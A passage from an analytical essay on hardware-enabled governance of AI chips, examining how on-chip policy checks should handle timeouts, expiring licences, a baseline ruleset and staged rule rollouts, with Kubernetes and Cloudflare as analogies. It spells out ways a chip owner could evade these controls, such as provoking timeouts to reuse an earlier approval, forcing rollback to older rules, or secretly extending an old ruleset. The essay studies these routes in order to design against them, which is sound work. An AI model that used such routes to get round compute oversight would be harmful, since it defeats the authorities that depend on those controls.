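Kubernetes lets its operators choose between the first two. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* describes how its API server can send each request to an outside program, called an admission webhook, in addition to applying its built-in rules. Operators can give the webhook 1 to 30 seconds to answer, and the default is 10 seconds according to *Admission Controllers*. If no answer arrives in time, the server rejects the request under the setting `Fail`, which is the default according to *The Wonders and Woes of Webhooks*. Under `Ignore`, it lets the request through, as caas-team's *webhookController.mutatingWebhookConfiguration* explains.

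Neither setting is right for every webhook. *Admission Controllers and Webhooks* calls `Fail` the safest option for strict security but warns that a misconfigured webhook can then halt a cluster's operations. Operators reduce this risk by exempting Kubernetes' own system components from the check. On a chip, the routines that install updates and renew licences would need a similar exemption from updatable rules.

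During Cloudflare's outage, the filter in effect failed closed at first, because visitors got error messages while the processors were overloaded. Cloudflare then switched the filter off, which made it fail open, and websites were available without that layer of protection for about 45 minutes. That was a reasonable choice because the filter was one of several defences.

Keeping the last verdict works best for conditions that rarely change, such as which accelerators belong to a cluster. The engine must reuse it only for the same request. Otherwise an owner could get a harmless transfer approved, then make the check on a forbidden transfer time out so that the earlier approval applies to it. Reusing a denial would keep an owner blocked even after they had corrected the problem.

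Throttling limits how much unchecked work an owner can do. An accelerator that runs at 10% speed for a day does as much as it would in 2.4 hours at full speed. That may be acceptable under a limit on total computation, but throttling helps less with data transfers. A network card slowed to one gigabit a second could still send 217 GB in 29 minutes.

If the accelerator keeps running while a check is late, the interlock can hold back the results. *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025) proposes a similar scheme for safety tests, in which the hardware encrypts a model's weights during training and releases them only after the model has passed. An owner then gains little from delaying the check, unless the work is useful inside the cluster. The engine still needs a final deadline, after which it must fall back on another response. If the verdict is "deny", the owner may have to return to the last approved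 checkpoint and lose the work done since.

For rules that count something, the engine could also assume the highest possible count when a check times out. If the rule that adds up receipts times out, the engine could count every operation that the chips could have performed in that period. An owner who caused timeouts would then only reach the limit sooner. If timeouts were common, this would penalize honest owners considerably. With 100,000 accelerators that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, a run at 40% of peak speed reaches a limit of 10²⁶ operations after about 29 days. If every check timed out, the engine would stop the run after about 12 days.

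The best response to a timeout probably depends on whether a mistake can be undone. For transfers of model weights, a chip could fail closed, blocking only the transfer. For limits on total computation, it could finish the check later. Petrie and Aarne don't propose a general response to timeouts, but they want false positives, in which a check blocks legitimate work, to be rare. If the chip fails closed, every timeout on a permitted workload is a false positive.

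Timeouts must be very rare. With 100,000 accelerators, 100 checks per step and 8.4-second steps, a training run performs about 100 billion checks a day. Keeping false blocks to one a day means that no more than about one check in 100 billion can time out. Owners may also find it hard to prove that a block was a mistake without revealing confidential work. For rules that classify workloads, Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer reproduce the error on a different, harmless workload. The same approach could work for timeouts.

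Dalrymple says owners should be able to trust that the hardware won't restrict their computing except under openly disclosed policies, and that there should be no secret way to shut it down. A rule written to become slow under rare conditions would be a secret way to do so. Meeting these conditions would therefore require publishing each rule's maximum running time, its budget and what happens when it times out. Dalrymple would allow policies to contain some confidential data, such as data for evaluations. The published maximum would have to hold for every possible value of that data, since owners couldn't check the actual values.

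### Expired licences and the baseline ruleset

An operating licence is designed to fail closed, meaning that the chip stops if the licence expires without being renewed. Petrie and colleagues argue that expiry is the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block a signal to stop. With an expiring licence, blocking messages only makes the chip stop sooner. If the chip kept running without a new licence, the owner could avoid the rules by disconnecting it.

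The drawback is that anyone who prevents a renewal, including a party that refuses to sign, can stop the chip. For rulesets that expire, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes requiring fewer parties to extend the current version than to approve a new one. This would also help if a new ruleset proved too slow, because the chips could keep using the old one while the new one was being fixed.

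Extensions create a loophole, though, because a party could sign a strict new ruleset and secretly extend the old one for its own data centres. One proposed remedy is to keep each party's signing key in a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not approve two versions for the same period.

A chip without a valid licence could fall back on the baseline ruleset, the minimal set of rules that nobody can revoke, instead of stopping altogether. Petrie and colleagues compare this ruleset to a bill of rights. The ruleset might allow any work on a cluster too small to be dangerous, provided its outside connection is too slow for it to join a larger cluster. It might also allow workloads that authorities have signed as safe, such as running a certain model with its safeguards in place. In Petrie and Aarne's version, the baseline also slows the accelerator.

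A chip could use the same baseline when a check times out. A saboteur would then gain less than from a complete stop, because some work could continue. An owner would gain from a timeout only if the baseline permitted something that the current rules forbid. This could easily happen over time, because authorities couldn't withdraw an irrevocable approval, and Petrie and colleagues note that a model's dangers may become clear only long after its release.

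Bugs in the baseline would cause the same problem, because the authorities couldn't patch them without the owners' cooperation. An owner who found a way to make a large cluster look small could keep using that trick, even after the current rules forbade it, by letting the licence expire or provoking timeouts. The baseline therefore has to be simple enough to test exhaustively. *International Security Applications* considers the baseline very difficult to build into early flexHEG devices and suggests adding it later.

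Handling timeouts separately from licence expiry would avoid part of this difficulty. A chip could block individual requests when a check times out and use the baseline only after its licence expires. An owner who wanted the baseline would then have to give up the licence for all work on that chip.

### Introducing a rule in stages

Cloudflare normally releases software in stages over hours or days. New code first handles employees' traffic, then a few non-paying customers' traffic, then traffic at three sites around the world, and finally all traffic. Filtering rules skipped these stages because they had to counter new attacks quickly, and the system that distributed them usually reached every machine in under three seconds. After the outage, Cloudflare decided to release rules in stages too, except in emergencies.

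A new chip policy could run first on recorded workloads and then on real ones without affecting them, with its time limit already in force. It could next control 100 chips, then 1,000, then 10,000. Each group should be a complete cluster, because a few test chips inside a large training run could delay all the others.

Staging is good at finding rules that are usually slow. It is much less useful for rare timeouts. If n independent checks produce none, the true rate is below about

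3/n

with 95% confidence. At the same rate of checks as before, 100 chips perform about 100 million a day. A day without timeouts therefore rules out only rates above three in 100 million, and at that rate 100,000 chips would still have 3,000 timeouts a day. A small test also can't show how a rule behaves when its tables grow with the cluster, and a hostile author could write a rule that stays fast until the rollout is over. The calculated maximum running time is still necessary.

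If a new rule times out too often, the chip could return to the old one automatically. It would need a fixed routine for switching between the rules and enough memory to hold both. Cloudflare's plan for undoing a rule required building the whole filter twice, which took too long to be useful during the outage.

Automatic rollback conflicts with Petrie and Aarne's goal of having guarantee processors reject older firmware, so that an owner can't return to more permissive rules. If timeouts triggered a rollback, an owner who disliked a new rule could send the chip inputs that take too long to check until it restored the old rule.

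The approving parties could reduce this risk by making the rollback an approved update. Along with version 8, they would sign a version 9 that contains the rules from version 7. They would release it only if chips belonging to several independent owners reported timeouts, so that no single owner could trigger the change. The version number would still go up, so the protection against older firmware would stay in place. However, chips without an outside connection would have to wait for someone to deliver version 9.

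Dalrymple suggests that chips might accept new policies as often as every 10 minutes, so that authorities could respond to an AI catastrophe. Testing new code in stages would take far longer. A chip could limit its fastest updates to changing data in rules that have already passed every stage, such as by lowering a threshold or adding an entry to a table with a fixed maximum size. Those changes would not affect the maximum running time, but they could still block legitimate work on every chip at once. An emergency change should therefore expire after a short time unless the parties confirm it.
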